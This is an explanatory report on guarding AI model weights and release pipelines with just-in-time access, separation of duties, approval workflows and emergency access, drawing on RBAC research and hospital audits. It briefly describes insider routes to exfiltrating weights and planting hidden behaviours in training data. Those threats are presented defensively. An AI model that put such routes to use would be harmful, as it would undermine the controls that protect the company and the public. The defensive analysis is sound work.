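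### Copies, renewals and accounts outside the scheme

The engineer's work leaves a copy of the weights on a test machine, and removing her access doesn't delete that copy. If thirty people can log in to the machine, their access to the copy has no time limit, even though the company strictly limits how long anyone can access the original. For research data, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend working copies that automatically become unreadable after a set time or when a project ends. This could also work for weights if the copy is encrypted and the test machine must keep fetching the key from the company. It would not affect a thief who had already decrypted the weights and moved them elsewhere.

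A more ordinary problem is that daily renewals can recreate standing access during working hours. AWS notes that the default maximum for activating a group membership in Microsoft's tool is eight hours. An engineer who finds requests tiresome can activate her access every morning, paste in yesterday's reason and have it all day. She has broken no rule, and the log shows an orderly series of requests.

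Eligibility can become permanent in a similar way. When a user's eligibility is about to expire, Microsoft's tool lets them request an extension, which an administrator must approve. Microsoft says this saves administrators effort because they can wait for requests to arrive, but an administrator who receives many requests at once may well approve them all. The 30-day reviews of privileged access that GSA recommends would help, provided the reviewer checks how often each person has used the permission.

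A one-hour session limit does little by itself, because software can renew access without anyone noticing. AWS says its command-line tool refreshes a user's role access in the background until the user's main login session ends, and administrators can let that login last up to seven days. The one-hour limit becomes useful when a tool such as TEAM also deletes the underlying permission, because the software can then no longer renew access.

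Just-in-time access may not cover accounts used by software. Azure administrators cannot make applications and other machine identities eligible for a role, because those accounts cannot perform the activation steps. If a program on Azure needs to read model weights, the company will probably give it standing access. Google's tool lets machine identities, including AI agents, request temporary roles for themselves. This shortens their access but, as with people, adds little protection if the tool grants every request.

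Some people also remain outside just-in-time access. Microsoft's tool does not let a company remove its last active administrator who can manage roles, because the company could then lock itself out. That administrator keeps standing power over everyone's access, including their own.

### A worked example with forty engineers

Suppose 40 engineers at an AI company can read its model weights. With standing access, each engineer holds the permission for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, for a total of 28,800 hours of access. If each engineer instead has access only during three two-hour sessions a month, the total falls to 240 hours, a 120-fold reduction. Someone who steals one engineer's account at a random moment then has a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the permission active.

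The failures above can greatly reduce that figure. If delays like those in AWS's example extend each two-hour grant to four hours, the total is 480 hours and the reduction is 60-fold. If the engineers activate their access for eight hours on each of 21 working days, the total is 6,720 hours and the reduction is only about fourfold. A single service account that can read the weights all month adds 720 hours, three times the forty engineers' combined total under the original plan.

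Privileged hours are also the wrong measure of the risk from an intruder who can wait. Three sessions a month is one every ten days on average. If sessions occur at random, the chance that an intruder in one account is present for at least one session within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

| Length of stay | Sessions expected | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 days | 1 | 63% |
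| 14 days | 1.4 | 75% |
| 122 days | 12.2 | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows use real medians. Kutscher reports that in 2025 the median intrusion investigated by Mandiant lasted 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion 122 days. These figures are only a rough guide, because they cover many industries and measure time inside an organisation, not inside one useful account. But spies are among the people most likely to want model weights, and the 120-fold reduction in hours provides almost no protection by itself against an intruder who stays for four months.

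Sessions aren't quite random either. If the engineer had a session exactly every ten days, an intruder who stayed for ten days would be certain to meet one. If all three sessions fell in the week before a model's release, the intruder would have a better chance of missing them. The number of accounts the intruder can watch makes a bigger difference. An intruder in two engineers' accounts has an 86 per cent chance of meeting a session within ten days. At any given moment, there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one of the forty engineers has a live session.

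An intruder who arrives while an engineer's session is open can't necessarily use it. One who knows only her password would still have to pass her login check, but one who controls her laptop, or has stolen the credential from it, can use the session while she does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that people do routine work from a low-privilege account and switch explicitly into a privileged one when they need it. An engineer who does this won't open email attachments with the account that can read the weights.

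An intruder with a usable session can copy very large files before it expires. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy, so an intruder could take nine of them in a two-hour session. Even the shortest temporary credential that AWS issues, at 15 minutes, would allow one. At 1 gigabit per second, the same file takes over two hours, so the session might end before the copy finishes, unless the storage lets a download continue after expiry, as AWS's links do.

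Expiry therefore works best against brief or opportunistic attackers. Someone who tries a stolen password once and moves on, or who finds an old token in a forgotten file, will nearly always find the permission switched off. Approval may stop a patient attacker who files a false request, but not one who uses a session that a colleague has properly approved for the real engineer. To guard against the second kind of attacker, the company needs a limit on how much data can leave the storage, or a broker that will copy the weights only to approved machines. If the limit were 100 megabits per second and the storage cut off downloads at expiry, a thief would need eleven full sessions to take one terabyte, which is nearly four months of one engineer's access.

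## How are conflicting roles found and kept apart?

A company keeps conflicting roles apart by deciding which duties no one person should combine, then writing rules that its software can check. Deciding mostly means imagining what a dishonest or careless employee could do with each pair of duties. The rules are harder to get right, because a company can bar the pairs of roles that look dangerous and still leave one person able to do everything.

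### A conflict matrix for an AI company

A conflict matrix is a grid that lists the same duties along both sides and shows which pairs conflict. Eight duties cover most of the process of building and releasing a model. Six form a sequence: preparing training data, training, writing evaluations (the tests a model must pass), grading the model's answers, approving the release and deploying the model. The other two, granting access and keeping logs, support the whole sequence.

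Official guidance offers only part of such a matrix. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, a web page that reproduces older NIST guidance, assigns programming, testing and configuration to different people. NIST's (2026) draft outline of controls for organisations that use predictive AI includes least privilege but not separation of duties. The outline is unfinished, and NIST assumes that organisations already apply its controls for moderate-risk systems, so the omission may mean little. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the outline as the latest draft in October 2026.

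The verdicts below are therefore judgements. They apply to models a company intends to release, since small experiments need fewer restrictions. "Bar" means nobody should hold both duties, and "Review" means one person may hold both if someone else checks the work.

| | Prepare data | Train | Write evaluations | Grade | Approve | Deploy | Grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | Review | | | | | | |
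| **Write evaluations** | Bar | Bar | | | | | |
| **Grade** | Bar | Bar | Review | | | | |
| **Approve** | Bar | Bar | Review | Bar | | | |
| **Deploy** | Fine | Bar | Fine | Fine | Bar | | |
| **Grant access** | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | |
| **Keep logs** | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar | Bar |

Twelve pairs within the six-step sequence carry some danger.

| Pair | What one person could do |
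|---|---|
| Prepare data and train | Plant a hidden behaviour and train it in before anyone else sees the examples |
| Prepare data and write evaluations | Put the test questions into the training data, so that the model has already seen the answers |
| Prepare data and grade | Plant a behaviour, then pass the answers that reveal it |
| Prepare data and approve | Release a model trained on examples they poisoned |
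| Train and write evaluations | Leave out the questions that their model fails |
| Train and grade | Raise their own model's scores |
| Train and approve | Wave their own model through to meet a deadline |
| Train and deploy | Deploy a different version from the one that passed |
| Write evaluations and grade | Settle a model's result alone, through the questions or the marks |
| Write evaluations and approve | Lower the pass mark for a model they want to release |
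| Grade and approve | Invent the scores that justify their approval |
| Approve and deploy | Release a model that nobody else has agreed to release |

Preparing data and training would be a barred pair, but researchers constantly change some data, train a small model and look at the effect, so a rule against doing both would stop much of their work. Having someone else review the data before a major training run protects the model with less disruption. In all three pairs marked "Fine", the deployer can release only what another person has approved.

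Barring an access administrator from the other duties does little if she can remove the restriction herself, so the access system should also refuse any grant she makes to her own account. She could still give a role to a friend, which is one reason to require a second person to approve grants.

Keeping logs conflicts with every other duty, because someone who held both could erase the evidence of their own wrongdoing. The worst pair in the grid is keeping logs and managing access, because one person could take a role, use it, give it up and then delete the record of all three steps.

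The grid also requires at least five staff. Training, grading and approving all conflict with one another, so they need three people, and access and logs need one more each. Five are enough if one person prepares data and trains, another writes evaluations, grades and deploys, and the other three take one duty each. A company that also barred the "Review" pairs would need seven.

### Four points at which to check

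A company can look for conflicts when it designs roles, when it assigns them, when someone activates one, and when someone acts.

An administrator who designs a role that includes both approving and deploying creates a conflict before anyone holds the role. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007) that if one role contains every permission needed for a sensitive task, no rule about combining roles can help, because its holder doesn't need another role.

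During provisioning, the system can compare a new role with the roles a person already has. This is the best point for most checks because the person never receives the dangerous combination. The check also has to include roles the person is eligible for but has not activated. Under just-in-time access, an engineer may be eligible for two conflicting roles and currently hold neither, so a check of active roles alone will miss the conflict.

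A check at activation can detect when a user tries to turn on a second role that conflicts with the first. Just-in-time tools already check eligibility and duration at this point, so a conflict check would fit there.

Only a check during the transaction can show whether a reviewer is approving her own work, because the system has to compare the person acting now with the people who handled the earlier steps. xAI had a review policy for Grok's prompt but apparently no software that enforced it at this stage.

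### Static and dynamic rules

A static rule prevents a person from ever holding two conflicting roles, while a dynamic rule lets a person hold both but not use them in the same session or on the same item. According to *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009), an online copy of a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn, an administrator can check a static rule just by looking at who has which role and what each role can do. A system can check a dynamic rule only while people are working, and it has to know both who is acting and in which role, but dynamic rules give the company more flexibility in how it uses its staff.

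Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001) proposed the versions of these rules used in the 2004 US standard for role-based access control. Each rule consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, which is at least 2. Under a static rule, nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. If *n* is 2, a person may hold only one of the roles. A company could choose a looser rule, such as one that bars anyone from holding three or more of its four purchasing roles.

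The standard's dynamic rule uses the same two elements, but it limits how many of the roles someone can activate in one session. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a shop where one person may work as both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. Supervisors approve corrections to an open cash drawer. A cashier who wants to act as a supervisor must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the drawer.

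Li and colleagues argue that session rules don't enforce segregation of duties. A person can log in under one role, do half of a sensitive task, log out, and log in again under the other role to finish it. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention limits "within or across" a user's sessions, but their formal definition applies to each session separately.

The shop's rule works because changing roles closes the cash drawer. But an edit to a training script stays open when its author logs out, so she could return as a reviewer and approve it. Session rules still help against an intruder who takes over a single session, because that session has fewer permissions. Limiting permissions in this way follows the principle of least privilege, which Li and colleagues think was the real motive for these rules.

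An item rule relies on a history of each piece of work. An engineer may train one model and approve another, but she may not approve a model she trained. Botha and Eloff cite the traditional requirement for two signatures on a cheque in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*. The same two managers may sign every cheque a company writes, as long as neither signs the same cheque twice.

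*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a dynamic policy that businesses used and computers could enforce efficiently, although the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria could not enforce it alone. The later standard for role-based access control has a similar weakness. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr) shows that it cannot express Nash and Poland's item rule. An AI company that buys an access product built to the standard may therefore have to enforce item rules elsewhere, such as in its code-review or release software.

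### Clark and Wilson's two mechanisms

In 1987 Clark and Wilson compared commercial security policies with military ones and explained why companies need a second person even when their software works perfectly. Their model aimed to keep data correct rather than secret. It combined separation of duty with well-formed transactions, in which people can change data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent.

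Their model therefore controls access with three-part entries that name a user, a program and the data that the program may handle for that user. Permission to use a spreadsheet program, for example, doesn't let someone open every spreadsheet. At an AI company, an entry might let an engineer use the training launcher on one dataset. The launcher would record the versions of the data and code, and the engineer couldn't change the dataset directly.

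A program can check that records are consistent with each other, but usually not that they are true. Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase with four steps: placing an order, matching the invoice to it, confirming that the goods have arrived and authorising payment. If one employee does all four, the records can match even though no goods exist. If different people do them, a false entry by one is likely to contradict what another can see.

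The policy can let one person perform more than one step. Li and colleagues suggest requiring at least three people for the whole purchase, and different people for ordering and paying. Under this rule, the person who placed the order could still record the invoice.

A log can show that a grader gave a model 98 per cent on a safety test but, as with invoices, it can't show that the figure was right. Having a second person regrade a random sample of the answers would provide some evidence that it was.

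### Walls built from what someone has already seen

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) bases access on the information a person has already seen, whereas the rules described so far depend on a person's roles or on who handled an item. Its model formalised a practice in finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. The Stock Exchange's version of this requirement had the authority of law in Britain at the time.

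The model groups files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes. An analyst may open a file if she has already opened files from the same company, or if she has opened nothing in that company's conflict class. A new analyst can therefore start with any file. If she first reads about Oil Company A, she can still read about Bank A but not about Oil Company B. If she starts with Oil Company B instead, she loses access to files about Oil Company A.

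Access rules based on what a person has already opened could suit outside evaluators who test unreleased models for competing AI companies. They could also separate test questions from training data within one company. An employee who has read the secret questions will still remember them after she loses her evaluation role, so the rules would keep her from editing that model's training data even after she changes jobs.

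Brewer and Nash showed that the minimum number of analysts equals the number of companies in the largest conflict class. Three competing AI companies would need at least three evaluators, one for each. More may be needed if analysts can choose which companies to read about. In one of Brewer and Nash's examples, five analysts each cover a different car company but all choose the same oil company, so nobody is left to read about its competitor.

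Information can also get around the wall through a third company's file. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies one of Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's file, the second can read it. Brewer and Nash prevented this by forbidding anyone who could read one company's files from writing to another's, unless the information they could read had been disguised so that nobody could identify the company.

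Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observed that this restriction let a person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's alternative adds walls as information moves. Evaluators have to write reports, so an AI company would probably need something closer to Kessler's version, or a person who removes identifying details before reports circulate.

A Chinese Wall policy can account only for information that passes through the computer, not for what people tell each other in conversation. It also has to cover each person's access across all programs. Brewer and Nash warned that if a system tracked each combination of person and program separately, someone could read both competitors' files by opening them in different programs.

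### A gap between three reasonable roles

Suppose an AI company has four permissions for changing its public model, and divides them among three roles.

| Role | Edit | Train | Approve | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Release manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The company wants to prevent anyone from editing, training, approving and deploying alone. An administrator sees that Trainers make changes and Reviewers approve them, so she bars anyone from holding both roles. Later, a Trainer also becomes a Release manager, a role that includes approving changes. The system allows this because he isn't a Reviewer, and he can now do all four things alone.

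Barring anyone from being both a Trainer and a Release manager fixes this. Only Trainers can edit and train, and only Release managers can deploy, so nobody can have all four permissions without holding both roles. The administrator's original rule doesn't help with this goal, because a Trainer who is also a Reviewer still can't deploy. It is still worth keeping for the stricter goal of preventing anyone from approving their own edits, which requires both rules.

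Neither rule stops a Release manager from approving and deploying a model alone, although the conflict matrix bars that combination. The company has to remove the power to approve from the Release manager role. If it then bars everyone from holding any two of the three roles, a change needs at least three people to get from editing to deployment.

A stricter rule for designing roles would have exposed the problem earlier. Li and colleagues describe a rule called complete exclusion, which Kuhn proposed in 1997. Once a company declares two roles exclusive, no other role may contain a permission that belongs to either of them. Under this rule, the Release manager role became unacceptable as soon as the administrator barred Trainers from being Reviewers, because it also included approval.

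### The difficulty of checking policies and rules

Li and colleagues treat this kind of gap as a confusion between a goal and a mechanism. The goal is a segregation policy, which requires that no group of fewer than *k* users together holds all *n* permissions in a set, where *k* is a number from 2 to *n*. The company in the example had four permissions and a *k* of 2.

The mechanism is a role-exclusion rule, which bars any user from holding *t* or more of a set of *m* roles, where *t* is a number from 2 to *m*. The administrator's rule had two roles and a *t* of 2. The standard calls such a rule "static separation of duty". Li and colleagues think this name is a mistake, because a company can adopt rules under it without ever specifying what the rules are supposed to achieve.

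They proved how hard three questions are to answer. Two are coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every large case.

| Question | Difficulty in general | What makes it manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Do the current assignments satisfy a segregation policy? | coNP-complete | It is quick when *k* is small |
| Do the current assignments satisfy the role-exclusion rules? | Quick | The system can count each user's roles separately |
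| Do the rules enforce the policy, whoever holds which roles? | coNP-complete, even when *k* is 2 and each rule bars one pair | Existing solvers handle most cases |

The policy is hard to check because it concerns groups. With 1,000 users, confirming that no single person has every permission takes 1,000 comparisons. Checking every pair takes 499,500, every group of three about 166 million, and every group of four about 41 billion. Li and colleagues prove that finding a small group with all the permissions is as hard as the set-covering problem, which involves choosing a few sets that together contain everything on a list.

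Role-exclusion rules are easier to check because they limit one person at a time. When someone gets a new role, the system only has to check that person's roles. But a system can satisfy the rules and still violate the policy, as with the employee in the example, who broke no rule but had every permission.

To find such a gap, a company can turn the question into a list of yes-or-no conditions. For the example, they are:

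- To edit and train, a person must be a Trainer.
- To approve, a person must be a Reviewer or a Release manager.
- To deploy, a person must be a Release manager.
- A person may not be both a Trainer and a Reviewer.

A SAT solver, a program that looks for an answer that satisfies all the conditions at once, would find the gap, which is someone who is a Trainer and a Release manager but not a Reviewer. If the company adds a condition against being both a Trainer and a Release manager, no answer exists, which proves that the rules enforce the policy. A person could check the eight possible combinations of three roles by hand, but thirty roles have more than a billion combinations.

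The solver must rerun only when the contents of roles or the inheritance between them change, not whenever someone joins the company. Companies also usually have far fewer roles than people. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

Role-exclusion rules cannot enforce every policy. Leaving aside role inheritance, they fail when fewer than *k* roles together contain all the permissions, because the company could give each of those roles to a different person without breaking any rule. The original roles in the example cannot guarantee that three people take part, because a Trainer and a Release manager have all four permissions between them. If no such group of roles exists, barring everyone from holding more than one role will enforce the policy, but most companies would find that unworkable.

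Less drastic rules can also forbid harmless combinations. Suppose four roles each contain one step of a task, and a company wants at least three people to carry it out. Li and colleagues' method produces four alternative rules, each of which makes three of the roles mutually exclusive and leaves the fourth free. Any one of them is enough, but each also bars some safe arrangements, so an administrator has to choose the one that causes the least trouble. Rules can match a policy exactly only when the policy requires two people, or as many people as there are roles.

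For most AI companies, the theoretical difficulty shouldn't matter much. Few policies will need more than three people, and a computer can make half a million comparisons very quickly. A company could use role-exclusion rules to block bad assignments as they happen, and run a direct check every night for any one or two people who have all the permissions for a sensitive task. The nightly check would also find gaps created when somebody adds a permission to an existing role.

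### Nested groups, inherited permissions and old jobs

A person can hold a role without being assigned it directly, because a senior role can inherit a junior role's permissions. Ferraiolo and colleagues' standard therefore applies conflicts to inherited roles too. For example, if an accounts receivable clerk may not also be a billing clerk, a supervisor who inherits the accounts receivable clerk's role may not be a billing clerk either.

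Nested groups can also give people conflicting permissions. Suppose a company adds its 30-person training team to an "incident responders" group so that they can help during an outage, and that group can approve and deploy changes. All 30 people now have conflicting permissions, although nobody edited their accounts. A check that runs only when a person receives a role would miss this. The company needs to check whenever someone changes a group's membership, a role's permissions or the inheritance between roles, and to trace each person's access through every layer of groups and roles.

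Static rules also catch some of the old roles that people keep when they change jobs. If a Trainer moves to the release team, the system won't assign her the conflicting new role until someone removes the old one. If the roles don't conflict, she will keep both.

Removing the old role promptly can create a different problem. Li and colleagues describe an employee named Bob who orders goods and then changes duties. The company replaces his permission to order goods with permission to authorise payments, so he can now authorise payment for his own order. Every static check would pass because he never held both permissions at once.

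A trainer who moves to the release team while her model is awaiting approval would be in the same position. Li and colleagues suggest clearing all unfinished tasks that involve a permission before taking it away, or keeping a history of those tasks. For a model that takes months to train, keeping a history is more practical.

Just-in-time access can make Bob's case routine. An engineer who is eligible for two conflicting roles could make an edit on Monday, let the permission expire, and approve her own edit on Tuesday. A company needs item rules more when its permissions are temporary, because people's current permissions show less about what they have already done.

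### Teams that are too small to divide the work

A five-person minimum is a problem for a start-up with three engineers, and for a larger company when two specialists are ill. Brewer and Nash raise the case of an analyst who must cover for a sick colleague. Her current permissions don't show whether this is safe, because she may have read a competitor's files last month. Whoever approves the substitution needs a record of the files she has opened.

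The start-up can reduce the team to three people by moving two duties outside it. A parent company or contractor could manage access, and an outside service could store the logs where none of the engineers can change them. One engineer would then prepare data and train the model, another would write evaluations, grade and deploy, and the third would approve.

With only two engineers, item rules work better than fixed roles. Each engineer can train models while the other grades and approves them. This combines grading with approval, so someone outside the team should occasionally regrade the tests. Software can also replace some human checks. For instance, a deployment program can block any model file whose digital fingerprint doesn't match that of the approved file. This removes most of the danger of letting one person both train and deploy models, provided that person can't alter the program.

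If one person has to do everything, the remaining option is for an outsider to review the finished work and its logs. The reviewer should not report to the person under review, and should choose which changes to examine. With weekly reviews, a bad change can last up to seven days, or about three and a half on average. That delay may be acceptable for an edit to a system prompt, which the company can reverse in minutes. But later review offers little protection against a bad decision to publish a model's weights, since the company can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

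## Who approves a request, and who can override the system?

Requiring a colleague to approve each request protects a company in three ways. The colleague can judge whether the stated reason makes sense. She is also a witness, so a dishonest requester has to assume that somebody will remember the request. And an intruder who has stolen the requester's account must also take over the colleague's.

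Most of the protection from requiring a second person's approval depends on that person reading the request. If the approver accepts every request, an intruder doesn't need to control a second account. The system still records both names, which may deter an employee but does little to deter an intruder using someone else's name.

If people share passwords, one person can use two logins to both request and approve access, and the log will still show two names. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested access to patient records at four hospital trusts in 2014 and reported in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* that staff at two of them had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. An engineer with both an ordinary account and an administrator's account could approve her own request without borrowing a login, so the approval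 tool has to recognise both accounts as hers.

### How carefully people check permissions

The best numbers on approval come from access reviews, in which managers periodically decide which of their staff's existing permissions to keep. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists to estimate the share of permissions in medium and large organisations that is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 per cent. The same paper cites a case study of a real review in which managers revoked only 1.2 per cent of permissions.

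If the specialists' estimate held in that organisation, the managers removed at most about one in 19 of the excessive permissions. The estimate came from ten people and was not measured in that organisation, but even if only 5 per cent of its permissions were excessive, the managers missed at least three-quarters of them.

Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 students in Germany, most of them studying business informatics or IT security. Each student played the manager of a fictional marketing department and decided whether to keep or revoke 160 permissions. Half were excessive, and a one-page description of the teams' work gave enough information to judge every one correctly. One group of 34 saw no preselected answer, a second saw "accept" already selected, and a third saw "reject".

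Students with no preselected answer kept 57.8 per cent of the permissions, when they should have kept 50 per cent. On average they left about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions in place and wrongly removed about 7 of the 80 that people needed. They leaned towards keeping access even though a refusal would not have annoyed any real colleague.

Managers in real companies have stronger reasons to lean toward approval. As Baumer and colleagues point out, people notice a mistaken revocation quickly and know who made it. Nobody notices a mistaken approval right away, and the manager shares the blame with everyone who approved the same permission before.

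These results apply only in part to just-in-time requests. Access stays in place if a reviewer does nothing, but is not granted if a request goes unanswered, so a tendency to do nothing should help limit access. But the requester is waiting, may be a friend, and will know who refused. The imbalance of blame is the same for reviews and requests.

Preselecting "reject" made students revoke more permissions, 77 on average instead of 68, but their decisions were no more accurate. Accuracy depended more on whether the preselected answer was right. When the researchers regrouped the decisions on that basis, the accuracy score was 93.1 per cent with correct answers preselected and 88.5 per cent with wrong ones. An approval tool that recommends an answer, whether from a fixed rule or an AI model, will therefore lead the people checking its recommendations to accept some of its errors.

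Time spent had no clear relationship with accuracy, except among the fastest students. The six who finished in six minutes or less scored 77.1 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for all participants. Leaving every permission untouched would have scored 87.2 per cent, so the hurried reviews were on average worse than no review. But the group was tiny, its scores varied widely, and one student who rejected everything could account for much of the shortfall.

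### Telling a real check from a routine one

*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the percentage of permissions that each review removes. It suggests that companies consider holding reviews less often if few permissions change. This advice is risky on its own, because a review that removes 1 per cent of permissions may mean that nearly all the access was justified or that managers approved almost everything without checking it.

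Refusal rates for just-in-time requests are ambiguous in the same way. The 40 engineers in the earlier example, with three sessions a month each, would file 1,440 requests a year. An approver might work for several years without seeing a malicious one, and would learn to expect that the next request is fine too.

A company can directly test whether approvers read requests carefully by planting false ones, such as a request with a closed ticket or a destination outside the approved machines. Planting one for every 50 requests would give about 29 tests a year. If the approvers caught all 29, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten requests of that type. That is modest assurance for a year of testing, but few other measures would reveal an approver who never reads the requests. Approving a planted request should not grant any real access.

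Approvers also need details they can check. If a request gives the ticket number, the model's name, the destination and the amount of data, a colleague who knows the project can notice a mismatch in a few seconds. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking for a second opinion when someone has decided unusually fast. They found that students judged their own performance fairly well, so it may be worth asking approvers how confident they were.

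### How many people should be able to approve?

Suppose a team has 30 engineers, any of whom can approve a colleague's request, and one of them is corrupt and wants an accomplice. If each of the other 29 independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one would help is about 25 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁹). If only three of those colleagues could approve requests, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

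However, a small pool of approvers is slower to respond. The last column below assumes each approver has a 50% chance of being free to answer within an hour, again independently of the others.

| Approvers who may answer | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that nobody answers within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 29 | 25% | Practically zero |

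Nearly all the gain in speed comes from the first ten approvers. Each approver after that saves almost no time but adds about as much risk as the one before. Five to ten approvers seem sensible for one site during working hours, and a company with engineers in several time zones might need that many in each zone.

The size of the pool matters less if the requester cannot choose from it. When the system picks an approver at random, a corrupt engineer has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching a corrupt colleague, whether the pool holds 3 people or 29. The company also has to watch for withdrawn requests, because a requester could cancel and refile until the system picks the approver he wants. Requiring two approvals also helps. In a pool of 29, the chance that at least two people are corrupt is 3.4 per cent, close to the chance that at least one is corrupt in a pool of three.

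The 25 per cent chance that a willing colleague exists overstates the danger in one respect, because the corrupt engineer still has to find that person. If he asks a colleague at random, he has a 99 per cent chance of revealing himself to an honest one.

Independence is the weaker assumption, and it makes requiring several approvals look safer than it is. Friends recruit friends, a foreign intelligence service that has approached one member of a team may well approach others, and colleagues may share a grievance against their manager. In an extreme case, corruption always affects whole teams, and 1 per cent of teams are corrupt. Each engineer still has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, but a corrupt engineer's teammates are all corrupt too, so requiring two or three approvals from them makes no difference. Choosing an approver from a different team, with a different manager, protects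 against this.

Carelessness is probably a bigger weakness than conspiracy in most companies. An approver who doesn't read requests can be an unwitting accomplice. If each approver has a 10 per cent chance of being one of these people, a pool of three has a 27 per cent chance of including at least one, and a pool of 29 has a 95 per cent chance. A requester can identify them without risk by noticing whose approvals arrive in ten seconds.

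### What hospitals learned about emergency access

Hospitals have used emergency access for decades, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to read the record. It is usually called break-glass access. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* explains that the name comes from breaking the glass on a fire alarm.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a patient record system in Norway. Staff normally saw only the records that their role allowed, but they could open others as an exception by giving a reason. They did this so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg concluded that these were no longer exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons were standard phrases that gave an auditor no useful information.

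*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, reached a similar result by simulation. A large hospital could not feasibly audit its entire log of extra access, and checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

Riksrevisjonen's audit suggests that little had improved by 2014. The trusts had three levels of access. Staff had normal access to the records of patients under their care. They could open the records of discharged patients or those in other departments by giving a reason, and some could also open any record in an emergency. In all four trusts, the software accepted any word or character as a reason, even a single full stop. Staff said the standard reasons offered did not fit their work. None of the trusts checked its logs systematically on its own initiative, and the few checks they ran were mainly at patients' request.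 Riksrevisjonen thought trusts would discover snooping almost only by chance.

At one trust, the University Hospital of North Norway, an employee who gave a reason to open a record also opened it to other staff for 24 hours, although the temporary access was meant for one person. At two other trusts, nobody used emergency access. At one of them, St. Olavs, so many staff could already open records by giving a reason that they had little need for it.

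By contrast, overrides were rare in Australia's national system, My Health Record. Patients can lock their records with a code, which a clinic or pharmacy can override when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The national audit office, ANAO, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, still only about 0.1 per cent of all access. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2 per cent of cases, and the other overrides were unnecessary because the record would have opened anyway.

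Patients had set an access code on only about 0.1 per cent of records, so staff who used the override encountered locked records far more often than they would have by chance. Some staff evidently knew what the override was for, and ANAO attributed the other uses to poor training.

There were so few cases that the agency running the system could ask for a written explanation of each one, which would have been unworkable in Norway. But some organisations never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. The agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. The review failed because nobody had decided what should happen after a bad answer.

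The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, later surveyed 150 clinics and 150 pharmacies that, according to the central logs, had used the override in 2022. *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024) reports that 65 per cent of respondents said they hadn't used it. Only about one in six gave the right number of uses, and fewer than 13 per cent reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 organisations with a written policy on recording emergency access, almost half said they kept no such records. A few respondents had used the override to look at their own health records.

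None of these studies measured how often staff read records out of curiosity or malice, but they do establish that the people in charge usually could not have known if they did. OAIC found that only 5 per cent of respondents gave no lawful reason for their use, which suggests that deliberate misuse may be limited.

Staff seem to turn to exceptions when the normal route is slow or doesn't fit the job. For example, nurses can override automated medicine cabinets to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides that were not urgent. It traces them partly to confusion about the rules and partly to inconveniences such as queues. If a company cuts its approver pool to three, leaves engineers waiting and gives them an emergency override, it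 can expect them to use it when nothing is urgent.

The most promising remedy from the hospital research is to make exceptions unnecessary. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log were a good guide to what the normal rules had missed. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, argues that access should follow the process of care, so that a referral, for example, could give the receiving specialist access to the patient's record. At an AI company, assigning an engineer to an incident could grant her the permissions for it without an override.

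The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells hospitals to treat each remaining exception as a nonconformity, a departure from the rules that someone must follow up. This is realistic only if exceptions are rare. A company that sees three emergency grants a month can investigate them all, but a rise to thirty is a reason to fix the normal approval process.

Emergency access is also easier to restrict at AI companies than at hospitals. An engineer handling an outage may urgently need to shut down a model or restore an earlier version. The emergency role can exclude permission to copy the weights to a new machine, because it is hard to think of an emergency that requires it.

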